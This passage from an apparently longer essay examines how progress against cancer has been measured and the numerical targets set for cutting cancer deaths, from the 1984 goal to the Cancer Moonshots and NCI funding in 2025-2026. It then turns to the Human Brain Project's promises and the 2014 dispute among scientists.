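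Survival is harder to interpret because it is measured from diagnosis. A man whose cancer will kill him at 70 regardless of treatment might be diagnosed at 67, after he develops symptoms. He would then live three years after diagnosis and count as a death within five years. If a screening test had found the same tumour at 63, he would have lived seven years after diagnosis and counted as a five-year survivor. With 100 such patients, screening would raise five-year survival from 0% to 100% without lengthening any lives. Epidemiologists call this lead-time bias.

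Screening can also find growths that look like cancer under a microscope but would never have caused harm. Suppose 40 of 100 patients survive five years, and screening adds 50 people with harmless growths, all of whom survive. Survival rises from 40% to 60% and incidence rises by half, but the same 60 people die. Bailar and Smith based their argument mainly on this problem. In trials of lung cancer screening with the methods of the time, doctors found more tumours, often earlier, and reported much better survival among the people they screened, but overall deaths hardly changed. Breast cancer incidence jumped in 1974, after the public learned that the wives of the President and Vice President had the disease, but there was no matching change in deaths.

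The death rate avoids both problems because it counts deaths in the whole population and ignores the date of diagnosis. But it is slow to reflect new treatments, leaves out pain and disability, and changes with smoking habits, which cancer researchers don't control. It is still the best of the three measures for judging whether fewer people are dying of cancer, which is what most of the public wanted.

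Officials had not settled how to measure progress when the programme began. The Senate asked the institute to convene a committee on the question only after the dispute over Bailar and Smith's article. In 1990 the committee recommended looking at mortality, incidence and survival together, along with early signs such as reduced smoking and advances in knowledge. It considered the direct measures central. The list was sensible, but it came 19 years after the Act, and a programme could improve on some items while getting worse on others.

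### "Losing the war"

John Bailar of Harvard and Elaine Smith of the University of Iowa calculated cancer death rates from US death certificates for 1950 to 1982, adjusted to the population of 1980. They concluded that "we are losing the war against cancer" and that 35 years of effort, mostly on treatment, were "a qualified failure". They wanted to move research money towards prevention.

The cancer death rate had risen by 8% since 1950, but without lung cancer it would have fallen by 13%. When colleagues urged Bailar and Smith to leave lung cancer out, the two replied that in fairness they would then have to leave out stomach and cervical cancer too, because those death rates had fallen for reasons largely unrelated to treatment. With all three removed, the rate barely changed, from 130.1 in 1950 to 128.9 in 1980. They acknowledged progress in some rarer cancers and in patients under 30,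 who accounted for only 1% or 2% of cancer deaths.

DeVita, by then the institute's director, and Korn answered in a letter to the journal that deaths in 1982 reflected the treatment of many cancers diagnosed between 1972 and 1975 or earlier, before the expanded programme could have had much effect. Bailar and Smith replied that most cancer deaths come within two or three years of diagnosis. The argument about delay was fair for breast cancer, whose patients often live longer, but delay alone does not easily explain why the overall death rate kept rising until 1991.

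Deborah del Junco and John Annegers, of the University of Texas, objected that a single average hid opposite trends. Between 1950 and 1980, cancer death rates had fallen in every age group they listed under 50 and risen in every older group. Bailar and Smith answered with absolute numbers. Among people aged 30 to 34, the rate fell by 31%, or about 8 deaths per 100,000. Among those aged 65 to 69, it rose by 21%, or 125 deaths per 100,000. Whether to give more weight to deaths at 30 than at 65 is a value judgement, and Bailar and Smith thought the public should make it openly. Another correspondent suggested that people who would once have died of heart disease were now living long enough to die of cancer.

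Four officials of the World Health Organization supported the pessimists. They found that treatment had had very little influence on deaths from the common cancers. In 28 developed countries, the age-adjusted cancer death rate rose by 19% for men and fell by 2% for women between 1960 and 1980. Other doctors accepted the criticism but did not accept prevention as the remedy. Albert Braverman, a New York oncologist, asked how many cancers besides lung cancer anyone knew how to prevent, and wanted more basic research instead.

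Eleven years later, Bailar returned to the subject in *Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar and Gornik, 1997), which found that the age-adjusted death rate had risen from 189.6 in 1970 to 203.0 in 1991 and then dropped to 200.9 in 1994. Since 1970, the rate had fallen by about a quarter among people under 55 and risen by 15% to 20% among older people. Bailar and Gornik attributed most of the changes to prevention, earlier detection and changes in how many people got cancer, and called the effect of new treatments on mortality "largely disappointing". They again recommended shifting a large amount of money to prevention, although they admitted there was no guarantee that prevention research would do better.

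The National Cancer Institute (1997) pointed out that it had calculated a fall of 2.6% the year before, against Bailar and Gornik's 1%. One likely reason for the difference is the choice of standard population. In the earlier example, suppose the death rate among younger people falls from 50 to 40 and the rate among older people rises from 1,000 to 1,050. If a tenth of the standard population is over 65, the adjusted rate falls from 145 to 141. If a fifth is over 65, it rises from 240 to 242. Bailar and Gornik used the population of 1990, and noted that officials had used those of 1940 and 1970, which were younger and so made the trend look better. Even the best measure therefore requires someone to settle details such as the standard population beforehand.

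Their proposed remedy was less precise than their calculations. Bailar suggested in an interview that two-thirds of the institute's budget should go to prevention. When The Cancer Letter asked how he had arrived at this figure, he called it a "rubber number".

### The death rate since 1991

Bailar and Gornik expected the death rate to keep falling as reduced smoking took effect, and it did. The American Cancer Society (2026) reports that it fell 34% from its 1991 peak to 2023. Five-year relative survival reached 70% for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021, according to HealthDay (2026), up from about half in the mid-1970s. Incidence is still rising for many common cancers, including breast cancer. Mortality, survival and incidence still give conflicting pictures of progress, though much less so than in 1986.

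The size of the fall in cancer death rates depends on the starting year. *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* (Jemal, Ward and Thun, 2010) reports that the rate among men rose from 249.3 in 1970 to 279.8 in 1990, then fell to 221.1 in 2006. The 2006 rate was 21% below the peak but only 11% below the 1970 rate. Among women, the rate fell 12% from the peak and 6% from 1970. Much of the rise before the peak came from smoking, so the fall measured from the peak includes the reversal of that earlier harm.

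The annual number of cancer deaths in the United States has risen because the population has grown and aged. The American Cancer Society expects 626,140 deaths in 2026, against 433,795 in 1982. *Meeting the Healthy People 2020 Objectives to Reduce Cancer Mortality* (Weir, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) found that death rates fell between 1975 and 2009 while the number of deaths rose. The society's *Cancer statistics, 2026* nevertheless estimates that the decline in death rates since 1991 has averted 4.8 million deaths, compared with the number there would have been if rates had stayed at their peak.

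### Smoking, screening and treatment

The society's researchers credit the decline to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, in that order, but do not say how much each contributed. Rebecca Siegel, who led the study, called the gain in survival a "stunning victory" that was largely the result of decades of cancer research (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Both statements can be true, because less smoking means fewer deaths but does not necessarily change how long patients live. Quoting only the survival figures therefore gives research more credit than the death rate supports.

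Goddard and colleagues (2024), in *JAMA Oncology*, used models of breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate cancer to estimate how many deaths prevention, screening and treatment averted between 1975 and 2020. They put the total at about 5.9 million. Prevention and screening accounted for about 80% of that total, and reduced smoking alone accounted for more than half of it. In breast cancer, treatment accounted for most of the averted deaths. Their total is higher than the American Cancer Society's, although it covers fewer cancers, partly because they counted from an earlier year and compared actual deaths with a modelled scenario in which people had kept smoking.

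Cancer research deserves some credit for the fall in smoking, since epidemiologists established the danger. But the main evidence was public by 1964, and the cancer programme had little early influence on policy. In November 1973 the Advisory Board passed a resolution naming cigarettes as a prime factor in the rise of lung cancer and sent it to the White House. Four months later nobody had publicised it, and The Cancer Letter reported that the White House had lost or overlooked it.

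The benefit of treatment is clearest in children. The National Cancer Institute's *SEER Cancer Statistics Review 1975-2014* gives the cancer death rate for children under five as 11.1 per 100,000 in 1950, 4.4 in 1982 and 1.9 in 2013. Bailar and Gornik attributed the improvement in children and young adults entirely to treatment. But children under 15 accounted for only 1,699 of the 529,904 cancer deaths in 1993, so even curing every childhood cancer would hardly have changed the national death rate.

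More recent figures for lung cancer suggest that Bailar and Gornik were too pessimistic about new drugs. *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers* reports that men's lung cancer death rate fell by 2.3% a year between 1999 and 2011 and by 4.4% a year between 2012 and 2024. Smoking had already been declining for decades, so its decline doesn't easily explain why the death rate began to fall faster, although newer screening may have helped. The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer doctors, reports that five-year survival for lung cancer that has already spread rose from 2% to 10%. Lead-time bias is less likely to explain this increase, because these patients were diagnosed late. Thompson says doctors can now cure more than half of cases of metastatic melanoma, once among the deadliest cancers. He attributes the advance to molecular biology tools developed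 with funding under the Act.

*An economic evaluation of the war on cancer* (Lakdawalla, Sun and colleagues, 2010) estimated that gains in survival between 1988 and 2000 gave American patients 23 million additional years of life, worth about $1.9 trillion. It concluded that patients received most of this value, and that drug companies and health care providers received between 5% and 19%. Even if the gains are only partly real, the sum is large compared with the institute's budget. But the estimate is based on survival after diagnosis, so its accuracy depends on how well the analysis separated longer lives from earlier diagnoses. It also counts survival gains from all causes, including research by companies and other countries, so it does not measure the return on the Act.

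### What would have happened without the Act

Some of the progress began too early for the Act to have caused it. Jonathan Rhoads, the Advisory Board's first chairman, acknowledged in 1991 that doctors had made much of the progress against Hodgkin's disease and leukaemia just before 1971, and that this had helped to inspire the Act. The virus programme was already seven years old when Nixon signed the Act. Deaths from stomach cancer have been falling around the world for decades, mainly because fewer people get the disease.

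The Act increased the money for research, but by how much is unclear. According to Benno Schmidt, who had led the Senate's panel, the cancer institute's budget grew about ninefold, from $181 million in 1970 to $1.713 billion in 1991, before adjusting for inflation. The budget of its parent organisation, the National Institutes of Health, grew nearly eightfold, from $1.05 billion to $8.154 billion. Korn thought the Act had led to more funding for all the institutes. The budget figures are consistent with that, but also with Congress having decided to spend more on medical research anyway, in which case the Act added much less.

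DeVita claimed that in the 1980s the National Cancer Institute had about a quarter of the NIH budget but paid for half of the country's molecular biology research. If so, some discoveries would probably have come later without the institute's money. Nobody can say how much later, or which scientists would have made them with other funding.

Canada offers a rough comparison because it had no National Cancer Act. *Progress in site-specific cancer mortality in Canada over the last 70 years* reports that Canadian death rates for both men and women also peaked more than 30 years ago and have fallen since. This makes it hard to credit the Act with the American turning point of 1991. But it doesn't show that the Act achieved nothing, because Canadians gave up smoking too and their doctors could use treatments that Americans had developed.

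## Numerical targets for cancer deaths, from the goal for 2000 to the Cancer Moonshots

In 1984, while the cancer death rate was still rising, the National Cancer Institute set a goal of halving the age-adjusted rate by 2000. Congress had included no such target in the National Cancer Act. American officials and charities have set several more targets since then, and most of them come much closer to an endpoint than "the conquest of cancer" did.

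### Half the death rate by 2000

The cancer death rate in 1980 was 168 per 100,000 people, so the goal of halving it meant a target of 84. According to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Details How Year 2000 Goal Can Be Reached*, the institute expected changes in diet to contribute 5 points of the 50 percent reduction, less smoking 15 and better treatment 30. It expected 575,000 Americans to die of cancer in 2000 if the rate stayed the same, and thought its plan would prevent 288,000 of those deaths. It asked for nearly $1.5 billion in fiscal 1986, rising to more than $2 billion in 1990.

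The newsletter said this might be the first time an NIH institute had tied its budget request to a specific number of lives. If Congress provided less than requested and the death rate stayed too high, people might be able to work out which strategies had been underfunded and how many lives had been lost as a result. The same article denied that the institute, the Senate's panel or any bill had ever predicted a cure by 1976. It did not mention the resolution in which both chambers of Congress had named 1976.

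The institute soon changed the baseline. In 1985 its Advisory Board approved a report that aimed for a death rate 50% below the one projected for 2000 (The Cancer Letter, *NCAB Approves Year 2000 Report*). The institute's staff expected lung cancer to keep rising for a while even if everyone stopped smoking at once, because people who had already smoked for decades were growing older. That was a fair reason for the change, but it made the target easier to meet and harder to check. If officials had projected a rate of 190, for example, the target would have been 95 instead of 84. Outsiders would have needed the projection as well as the death rate to judge the result.

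The report also set objectives for some of the causes of cancer deaths:

| | Starting level | Objective for 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who smoke | 33.8% | 15% or less |
| Women aged 40 to 70 who have a mammogram every year | 15% | 80% |
| Dietary fat per person per day | 160 grams | 100 grams |
| People with obesity | 20% | 5% |

These milestones were useful because officials could see within a few years whether smoking was falling fast enough. The evidence behind them was uneven. Researchers had established beyond reasonable doubt that smoking was dangerous, but the report's estimate of the share of cancer deaths due to diet ranged from 10% to 70%, and trials of dietary changes were still under way.

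The plan for treatment was weaker. The report assumed that survival would improve by 1.5% each year over the year before, which would raise five-year survival from 49% to about 61% over 15 years. Survival had improved at least that quickly between the early 1960s and the mid-1970s, from 38% to 48%, but had then risen by only about one point. The institute was therefore assuming a return to the earlier pace, although it said it had not counted on any breakthroughs. By 1986 it expected less from treatment, and put the likely contribution at 20% to 25% in *The Next Fifteen Years*, published by an association of community cancer centres (ACCC).

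By late 1989 Peter Greenwald, who had helped draft the goal, was telling reporters that cutting cancer deaths by one-half, "or perhaps one-quarter", was still reachable. John Bailar, the programme's best-known critic, said there was "no hope whatever" (both in the Los Angeles Times' *'War on Cancer' Strategy Challenged by Critics*). The institute's budget for fiscal 1990 was $1.56 billion, compared with the $2.2 billion it considered ideal.

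Bailar was right. Friedman (2009) recalls in *The Promise of Comprehensive Cancer Control* that the failure was apparent by the mid-1990s. Healthy People 2010, a federal list of health objectives, gives an estimate of 552,200 cancer deaths for 2000. This was 22,800 below the institute's old projection, or about 8% of the reduction it had planned. The comparison is rough because both figures are estimates. In 1990 the institute was receiving about 70% of the money it wanted, so a lack of money does not easily explain so large a miss. Much of the plan depended on what people ate and smoked, and the institute could do little about either.

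### Two goals for 2015

In 1996 the American Cancer Society challenged the United States to halve its cancer death rate between 1990 and 2015. The rate had been falling for only about five years. Byers, Barrera and colleagues (2006) assessed the country's progress at the halfway point in *A midpoint assessment of the American Cancer Society challenge goal*. The society came to expect only about half of the targeted reduction, according to CancerNetwork's *ACS may miss its goal of decreasing ca incidence by 25%*.

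That forecast was accurate. The rate fell by 26%, with declines of 32% among men and 22% among women, according to Pharmacy Times' *ACS cancer mortality reduction goal falls short*. The American Cancer Society (2016) had to estimate the 2015 rates by extending the trend from 2010 to 2014. The society controlled even less of the outcome than the government did, but it handled its target well. It named a baseline year and kept it, checked progress, and reported in its own journal that it had missed the target.

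The National Cancer Institute's next goal was much more ambitious. In 2003 its director, the surgeon Andrew von Eschenbach, announced that it would seek to eliminate suffering and death due to cancer by 2015. In an interview on the institute's website (Miller (2003), in *2015*), he said that knowledge, technology and resources were growing so quickly that progress would become exponential. He compared the growth of knowledge to a penny that doubles every day, which is worth 64 cents after a week and more than $5 million after 30 days.

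Von Eschenbach's main figure for this growth was the number of published papers on cancer, which had risen from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million. That is exponential growth, but the number doubled only about every nine years, and at that rate it would have grown about two and a half times by 2015. The number of papers is also a poor measure of how close doctors are to preventing deaths. By his own account, knowledge of cancer had grown enormously since 1971, yet the death rate in 2003 was only modestly lower.

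Von Eschenbach meant the goal more loosely than its wording, which set a clear endpoint of no deaths from cancer. In the same interview he said the goal did not mean "curing" cancer, and that doctors would eliminate some cancers and turn others into chronic diseases that people could live with. He did not say how few deaths would count as success. *Progress With a Purpose*, a 2006 article defending the goal, called the route to it "not a defined roadmap".

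Many scientists objected. The Cancer Letter's *Scientists, advocates voice objections to von Eschenbach's conflicts, 2015* (November 2005) reported that the directors of cancer centres were planning their own blueprint, which one of them said would be "honest". Von Eschenbach recalled in MedPage Today's *Andrew von Eschenbach and the Cancer Cure* (2016) that the biologist David Baltimore had told him his goal was dangerous and irresponsible. Von Eschenbach replied that it might take scientists forever to work out how an airliner crosses the Atlantic and lands in Paris, but his five-year-old grandson could stop it from landing there if he had a few tools and 48 hours. In the same way, he said, doctors could stop cancer without understanding everything about it.

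He had a point, as the use of lime juice against scurvy shows. But a child can wreck an airliner to stop it, whereas a doctor has to stop the cancer without killing the patient. The analogy also gives no reason to expect success by 2015 in particular.

Nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer in 2014. Harold Varmus, a later director of the institute, said the claim about 2015 was not based on reality, according to Big Think. Von Eschenbach told MedPage Today that the way he announced the goal was the biggest mistake of his life, but he still thought the idea was right.

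### A decade's progress in five years

President Barack Obama announced the first Cancer Moonshot in January 2016 and put Vice President Joe Biden, whose son Beau had died of brain cancer the year before, in charge of it. It aimed to make ten years' progress in five. Vincent DeVita, who had directed the cancer institute when it set its goal for 2000, welcomed the money but warned against putting a "date certain" on the effort, because biology is too uncertain (Science Friday's *Pioneering Cancer Doc Foresees 'The Death of Cancer'* (2016)).

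The institute appointed a Blue Ribbon Panel of scientists and others, which recommended ten areas of research. In December Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which gave the Moonshot $1.8 billion over seven years. By early 2022 the institute had used the money for more than 70 research consortia and more than 240 projects, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI starts to unpack Biden's Moonshot 2.0 goal* (2022).

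Biden particularly wanted hospitals and researchers to share their data. One cancer specialist told HemOnc Today (2017) that Beau's doctors in New York had been unable to send his brain scans to specialists in Texas because their computer systems were incompatible. The article called data sharing one of the Moonshot's hardest tasks. After leaving office, Biden worked on the same problem through the Biden Cancer Initiative, which also aimed to improve patients' access to trials and care, Fortune (2017) reported.

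The Moonshot's goal was "a decade's progress in five years", but nobody had defined a year's progress. One possible definition uses the death rate, which fell by 1.4% a year from 2000 to 2015, according to the National Cancer Institute's *NCI study outlines opportunities to achieve President Biden's Cancer Moonshot goal*. Ten years at that pace gives a fall of 13%, and achieving the same fall in five years requires 2.8% a year. From 2016 to 2019 the rate fell by 2.3% a year, which over five years would be 11%, so by this definition the Moonshot nearly met its goal.

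However, the Moonshot can't have caused much of that improvement. Congress did not provide the money until the end of 2016, and new research usually takes years to reach patients. The faster decline came largely from lung cancer, whose death rate had been falling by 4.7% a year since 2014. Ned Sharpless, the institute's director, nevertheless told its Advisory Board in 2022 that the first Moonshot was a "really large contributing factor" to the progress of the previous five years. He cited consortia and projects that the money had paid for, but these are not evidence that fewer people died.

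### Half the death rate by 2047

On 2 February 2022 Biden, by then President, relaunched the Moonshot with a goal of cutting the age-adjusted death rate by at least 50% over 25 years. He also wanted to improve the experience of patients and their families, and to "end cancer as we know it", though he did not say how to judge whether that had been achieved. Some later writers have confused the two Moonshots. For example, the Canadian article *Shooting for the Moon* dates the 50% goal to 2016.

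Sharpless told the Advisory Board that the goal meant cutting deaths from 146 per 100,000 to 73. He liked the measure because it avoids lead-time bias, and he called the goal "very achievable" because the rate had been declining since the 1990s. Better treatments alone would not be enough, so Biden set up a Cancer Cabinet of federal agencies, including the environmental and veterans' departments. He also wanted to make up more than 9 million cancer screenings missed during the pandemic. But he announced the goal without new research money, and the Cures Act funds were due to run out in fiscal 2023.

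Scientists at the institute then calculated whether the country was on course. In *Opportunities for Achieving the Cancer Moonshot Goal of a 50% Reduction* (2023), Shiels, Lipkowitz and Campos used cancer registries and death records for 2000 to 2019. Meredith Shiels, who led the work, said in Healio's *Cancer death rates must decline faster to achieve moonshot goal* (2023) that they had estimated the death rate in 2047 if current patterns continued. They projected a fall of 44%. To reach 50%, the rate would have to fall by an average of 2.7% a year instead of 2.3%.

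These percentages compound, because each year's fall applies to a rate that is already lower. If the rate falls by 2.3% a year, it is 0.977 times its starting level after one year and 0.977 to the power of 25, or about 0.56 times, after 25 years. That is a total fall of about 44%, whereas adding the yearly percentages would give 57.5%. The last column below starts from Sharpless's figure of 146.

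| Annual fall | Share left after 25 years | Total fall | Deaths per 100,000 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4%, as in 2000–2015 | 0.986²⁵ ≈ 0.70 | 30% | 103 |
| 2.3%, as in 2016–2019 | 0.977²⁵ ≈ 0.56 | 44% | 82 |
| 2.7%, as the goal requires | 0.973²⁵ ≈ 0.50 | 50% | 74 |

To meet the goal, the country would have to cut the death rate almost twice as fast as it did from 2000 to 2015, but only modestly faster than it did from 2016 to 2019. The more recent trend rests on four years of data, a short period from which to project the next 25 years.

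The starting year matters too. If 146 was the rate for 2019, the last year in the data Sharpless showed, there were 28 years left until 2047. A steady decline of 2.3% a year, without any acceleration, would bring the rate to about 76, only slightly above the target of 73.

On the other hand, the overall decline is likely to slow even if progress against each cancer continues. Suppose that lung cancer causes a quarter of cancer deaths and its death rate falls by 4.7% a year, while the rate for all other cancers falls by 1.5%. The overall rate at first falls by 2.3% a year. After 25 years, the lung cancer rate has fallen by 70% and lung cancer causes about an eighth of cancer deaths, so the overall rate is falling by 1.9% a year. The total fall over the 25 years is 41%, compared with 44% if the overall rate had kept falling by 2.3% a year.

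The actual figures for other cancers are somewhat concerning. The decline in prostate cancer deaths slowed from 3.4% a year to 0.6% after 2013, and the death rate from pancreatic cancer has been rising slightly. Shiels thought the country might still reach the goal by using proven methods more widely, such as helping people stop smoking, colonoscopies, hormone therapy for breast cancer, and treatment for hepatitis, which can cause liver cancer. Her colleague Neal Freedman added that blockbuster drugs for common cancers or much better screening tests would also help a lot.

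### Targets and trends

The same arithmetic can be used to compare how difficult the targets are. It does not work for von Eschenbach's goal of zero deaths, because a rate that falls by a fixed percentage each year never reaches zero.

| Target | Annual fall needed | Trend around the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cancer Institute: half the 1980 rate by 2000 | 3.4% | Rising | Missed by a wide margin |
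| American Cancer Society: half the 1990 rate by 2015 | 2.7% | Falling by less than 1% | Fell 26% |
| Healthy People 2020: 10% to 15% below 2007 by 2020 | 0.8% to 1.2% | Falling by 1.4% | Overall target met by 2019 |
| American Cancer Society: 40% below 2015 by 2035 | 2.5% | Falling by 1.4% | Due in 2035 |
| Second Moonshot: half the 2022 rate by 2047 | 2.7% | Falling by 2.3% | Due in 2047 |

The American Cancer Society's first target and the second Moonshot's both require the cancer death rate to fall by 50% in 25 years, or 2.7% a year. When the society set its target, the rate had barely begun to fall, and the decline had to become several times faster to meet it. By 2022 the rate was already falling at more than half the required speed.

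Healthy People 2020, the federal government's list of health objectives for the 2010s, had the easiest target. According to Weir and colleagues, it aimed to reduce death rates for selected cancers by 10% to 15% between 2007 and 2020. At the existing pace of 1.4% a year, the overall cancer death rate would fall by 17% over those 13 years. *Surveillance for Cancer Incidence and Mortality* gives the objective for all cancers together as 161.4 deaths per 100,000. The rate was already down to 146 when Biden set his goal. The country met the target, but that shows almost nothing about whether the government's cancer programmes had worked.

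This also makes the second Moonshot hard to judge. If the death rate in 2047 is 73, its supporters can say it met its goal. But the rate might have fallen to 82 anyway, so the programme could account for at most the last 9 deaths per 100,000 of the decline. If the rate is 78, the programme will have missed its goal even though the country did better than projected. A fairer test would compare the result with the projection of 82, preferably with separate projections for each type of cancer, since the mix of cancers changes the trend.

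Setting targets close to the trend is defensible, because the decline continues only if people keep giving up smoking and doctors keep adopting better treatments, some of which come from the institute's research. A plausible target may also be more useful to officials than one that nobody believes. But this defence depends on the programme having helped to keep the decline going, and showing that requires evidence about particular treatments and policies, not just the national death rate.

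The American Cancer Society set its target for 2035 differently, by applying the favourable trends among college graduates to the whole population (American Cancer Society (2019)). A large group of Americans is therefore already making such progress with existing medicine, but the rest of the country may not be able to match it, since graduates differ in income, work and access to care. According to The ASCO Post, the society's own modelling suggested that better screening and healthier habits would bring a fall of 33.5%, short of its 40% target.

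### Money and grants since January 2025

Biden left office in January 2025, 22 years before his target was due. His successor, Donald Trump, proposed cutting the cancer institute's budget for fiscal 2026 by 37% or 40%, but Congress gave the institute slightly more than before. Anthony Letai, the institute's director since September 2025, gave this account at a large meeting of cancer researchers in April 2026 (Fierce Biotech's *AACR* (2026)). He said funding was strong and blamed "misinformation" for much of the anxiety about it. For fiscal 2027, Trump proposed cutting NIH's budget by about 11% but not cutting the cancer institute's.

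Letai acknowledged that the institute had awarded fewer grants in 2025 but said it had given outside researchers more money than in any previous year. Both can be true because the institute had begun to pay for more grants in full at the start instead of year by year. For example, an agency with $10 million a year, whose five-year grants each cost $500,000 a year, can support 20 grants at once, with four ending and four starting each year. If it switches to paying for new grants in full, it still owes $8 million in the first year for the 16 older grants, and the remaining $2 million does not cover one new grant at $2.5 million. Once the older grants have ended, it can again start four a year.

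So Letai's argument that the number of new grants would recover was sound, provided the budget holds up. But scientists who need a grant during the change can't wait several years. He expected the institute to fund 11% of applications from then on, a lower share than in past years. In 1984, when the institute was planning to halve the death rate, it expected to fund about 30%. Letai also said that early-career researchers had received fewer of the main NIH grants in 2025, and promised to bring the number back up in 2026.

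The administration cancelled 181 of the institute's grants, worth more than $317 million, in roughly the first half of 2025, according to WXXI News' *Cancer disparities researchers say federal funding changes have disrupted their work*. Many funded research on why some groups of Americans die of cancer more often than others. Courts later restored many of the grants cancelled across NIH, but there were further cancellations. In a survey of 122 researchers in this field, 78% said they had been unable to apply for funding and 59% said the changes had disrupted their projects. The survey was small, and people whose work had suffered may have been more likely to answer it.

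These cancellations are directly relevant to the Moonshot's target. In 2023 Monica Bertagnolli, then the institute's director, said that halving the death rate in 25 years would be "impossible without addressing cancer health equity". NIH told reporters in 2026 that research on disparities was still a priority for the institute. Mariana Stern, a cancer researcher at the University of Southern California, said she had reworded some funding requests and changed the focus of other work to comply with the new rules.

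The registries that record cancer cases have also lost money. Scarlett Lin Gomez, who runs one in the San Francisco area, said the cut was by far the largest in the 53 years the institute had funded her registry. She had let about seven people go from a staff of roughly 50 and expected to lose five or six more. Officials can calculate the national death rate without these registries, because it is based on death certificates. But they need the registries to tell whether a change in that rate comes from fewer cases or better survival.

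Trump's proposal for 2027 protects the cancer institute's own budget, but that budget funds only part of cancer research. Robert Vonderheide, who directs the University of Pennsylvania's cancer centre, told Fierce Biotech that 40% of its members' NIH money comes from other institutes. NIH's director made a similar point in 1971, when he argued against separating cancer research from the rest of medicine.

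In July 2026 the cancer institute had awarded fewer new grants than at the same point in previous years. Letai announced that by October it had paid out all its grant money for fiscal 2026 (The Cancer Letter, *Letai announces*, 2026). The slow pace therefore left no grant money unspent, but the institute may still have supported fewer scientists.

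## The Human Brain Project's promise and the scientists' revolt of 2014

In a 2009 TED talk, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), promised to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer, modelling its 86 billion neurons and the 100 trillion connections between them. "We can do it within 10 years," he told the audience, and said that a hologram would then come and talk to them. According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong—and How to Fix It*, he also suggested that the model might be conscious, and that it would lead to new drugs, faster computers and perhaps intelligent robots. Although the promise had a deadline, neuroscientists had no agreed way to tell whether such a simulation had succeeded, whereas anyone can check a target for cancer deaths against death certificates.

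Markram first became known for his experiments. In 1994 he became the first scientist to attach tiny pipettes to two living neurons at once and measure the signals passing between them. He later grew frustrated that researchers were publishing tens of thousands of studies a year while doctors got hardly any better at treating brain disorders. His son has autism, and Markram told a newspaper that he wanted to step inside a simulation of the boy's brain and see the world as he did.

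In 2005 he founded the Blue Brain Project, which used an IBM supercomputer to simulate a small piece of a rat's brain. That piece had about 100,000 neurons, according to *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014), and a human brain has about 860,000 times as many. When the European Union chose to fund the Human Brain Project in January 2013, Markram had not published a comprehensive account of the rat work in a peer-reviewed journal. A first draft of the rat circuit appeared in *Cell* in autumn 2015, according to the European Commission (2015).

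### An infrastructure that would "ultimately" emulate the brain

The grant proposal was more cautious than the talk. *Human Brain Project*, an assessment for the Commission by Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), quotes the proposal's aim as building "an integrated ICT infrastructure" for a global research effort. This information and communication technology was to consist of shared databases, software and supercomputers. The same sentence of the proposal ended with the aim "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". In a 2012 summary that the Human Brain Project later put on its website, its leaders promised to lay a "technical foundation" for a community effort to achieve new understanding, treatments and computers.

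It is much easier to tell when an infrastructure is finished than when a computer emulates the brain. Outsiders can check whether a database exists, whether the software runs and whether anyone uses them. To check an emulation, they would first need a list of the capabilities that count, and the word "ultimately" set no date for any of them. In his talk, Markram had instead given a date for the simulation and treated the computing mainly as a means to it.

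Both goals continued to appear in descriptions of the project. In July 2014 Robert Madelin, a senior Commission official, described the central aim as a "world-class experimental facility" for studying the brain. The following March, Science|Business' *Europe’s €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says* still described an attempt to model the brain down to individual cells within ten years. Supporters could use the simulation to inspire the public and the infrastructure to reassure sceptics, without anyone having to decide which goal the project would be held to.

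### How the flagship competition worked

The Human Brain Project's money came from a programme that was partly industrial policy. In 2009 European Commission officials feared that Europe was falling further behind the United States in computers and digital services. They began planning "flagship" projects of at least €1 billion each, which would "enable Europe to take the lead" in emerging technologies. The Commission asked for proposals in July 2010. The selection criteria included scientific vision, impact on society and the size of the research community taking part.

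In January 2013, a jury of 25 experts chose the Human Brain Project and a project on graphene, a form of carbon, from six finalists. According to Scientific American, at least one juror was a neuroscientist, but the rest came from other fields. The Commission did not publish the jurors' names even after the decision, and told the magazine that secrecy protected them from personal and professional repercussions. Most of the jurors were poorly placed to judge whether anyone could simulate a human brain in ten years, although a mixed jury makes sense for comparing a brain project with a materials project. The secrecy also made it hard for neuroscientists to find out who had judged the brain project.

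The Commission also meant to provide only about half of the announced €1 billion, and partners had to raise the rest. To join as a partner, a scientist would first have to win a grant from a national or regional agency, and the project's managers would then have to accept the work on their own terms. Frégnac and Laurent called the partners' half of the budget "entirely hypothetical" in 2014. More than a year later, few governments had committed any money.

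Christoph Ebell, who became the project's executive director during the crisis, thought the competition had encouraged people to exaggerate. The sums were large and politicians wanted something thrilling, so at meetings "someone says that you have to write that up in a more exciting way". Others, including the scientists, then repeated the bigger promise. He called this a feedback loop, and thought Markram had told the officials exactly what they wanted to hear.

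Ebell had some motive to blame the competition for problems he had inherited, but the project's critics gave similar accounts. Zachary Mainen, a neuroscientist in Lisbon, said in Neuroskeptic's *What's wrong with the Human Brain Project?* (2014) that many who joined had thought the hype was acceptable salesmanship and would subside. Frégnac and Laurent admitted that they too had joined despite disagreeing with some of the promises, because such an opportunity seemed unlikely to come again. Scientists who doubted the simulation thus helped make the proposal look like the whole field's plan.

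### The removal of cognitive neuroscience

The project started in October 2013 with a "ramp-up" phase of two and a half years, for which the Commission provided €54 million. Work on the plan for the much larger second phase began only three months later. Markram, the neurologist Richard Frackowiak and the physicist Karlheinz Meier formed the executive committee that ran the project. In spring 2014 they proposed to reduce experimental neuroscience, end research on monkeys and other primates, and remove cognitive neuroscience from the core of the project.

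Cognitive neuroscientists study how the brain produces abilities such as making decisions and controlling emotions. Under the new plan, they could take part only as partners, so they would have to find their own funding. The remaining neuroscience was mainly simulations, human brain imaging and atlases (maps of the brain's structure).

Stanislas Dehaene of Paris, who led the cognitive work, withdrew from the second phase on 30 May. Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan* quotes his complaint about "bureaucracy, gobbledegook and absence of transparent democratic reviewing". He also saw no need to rewrite the project within months of its launch. The executives still submitted the plan to the Commission in June.

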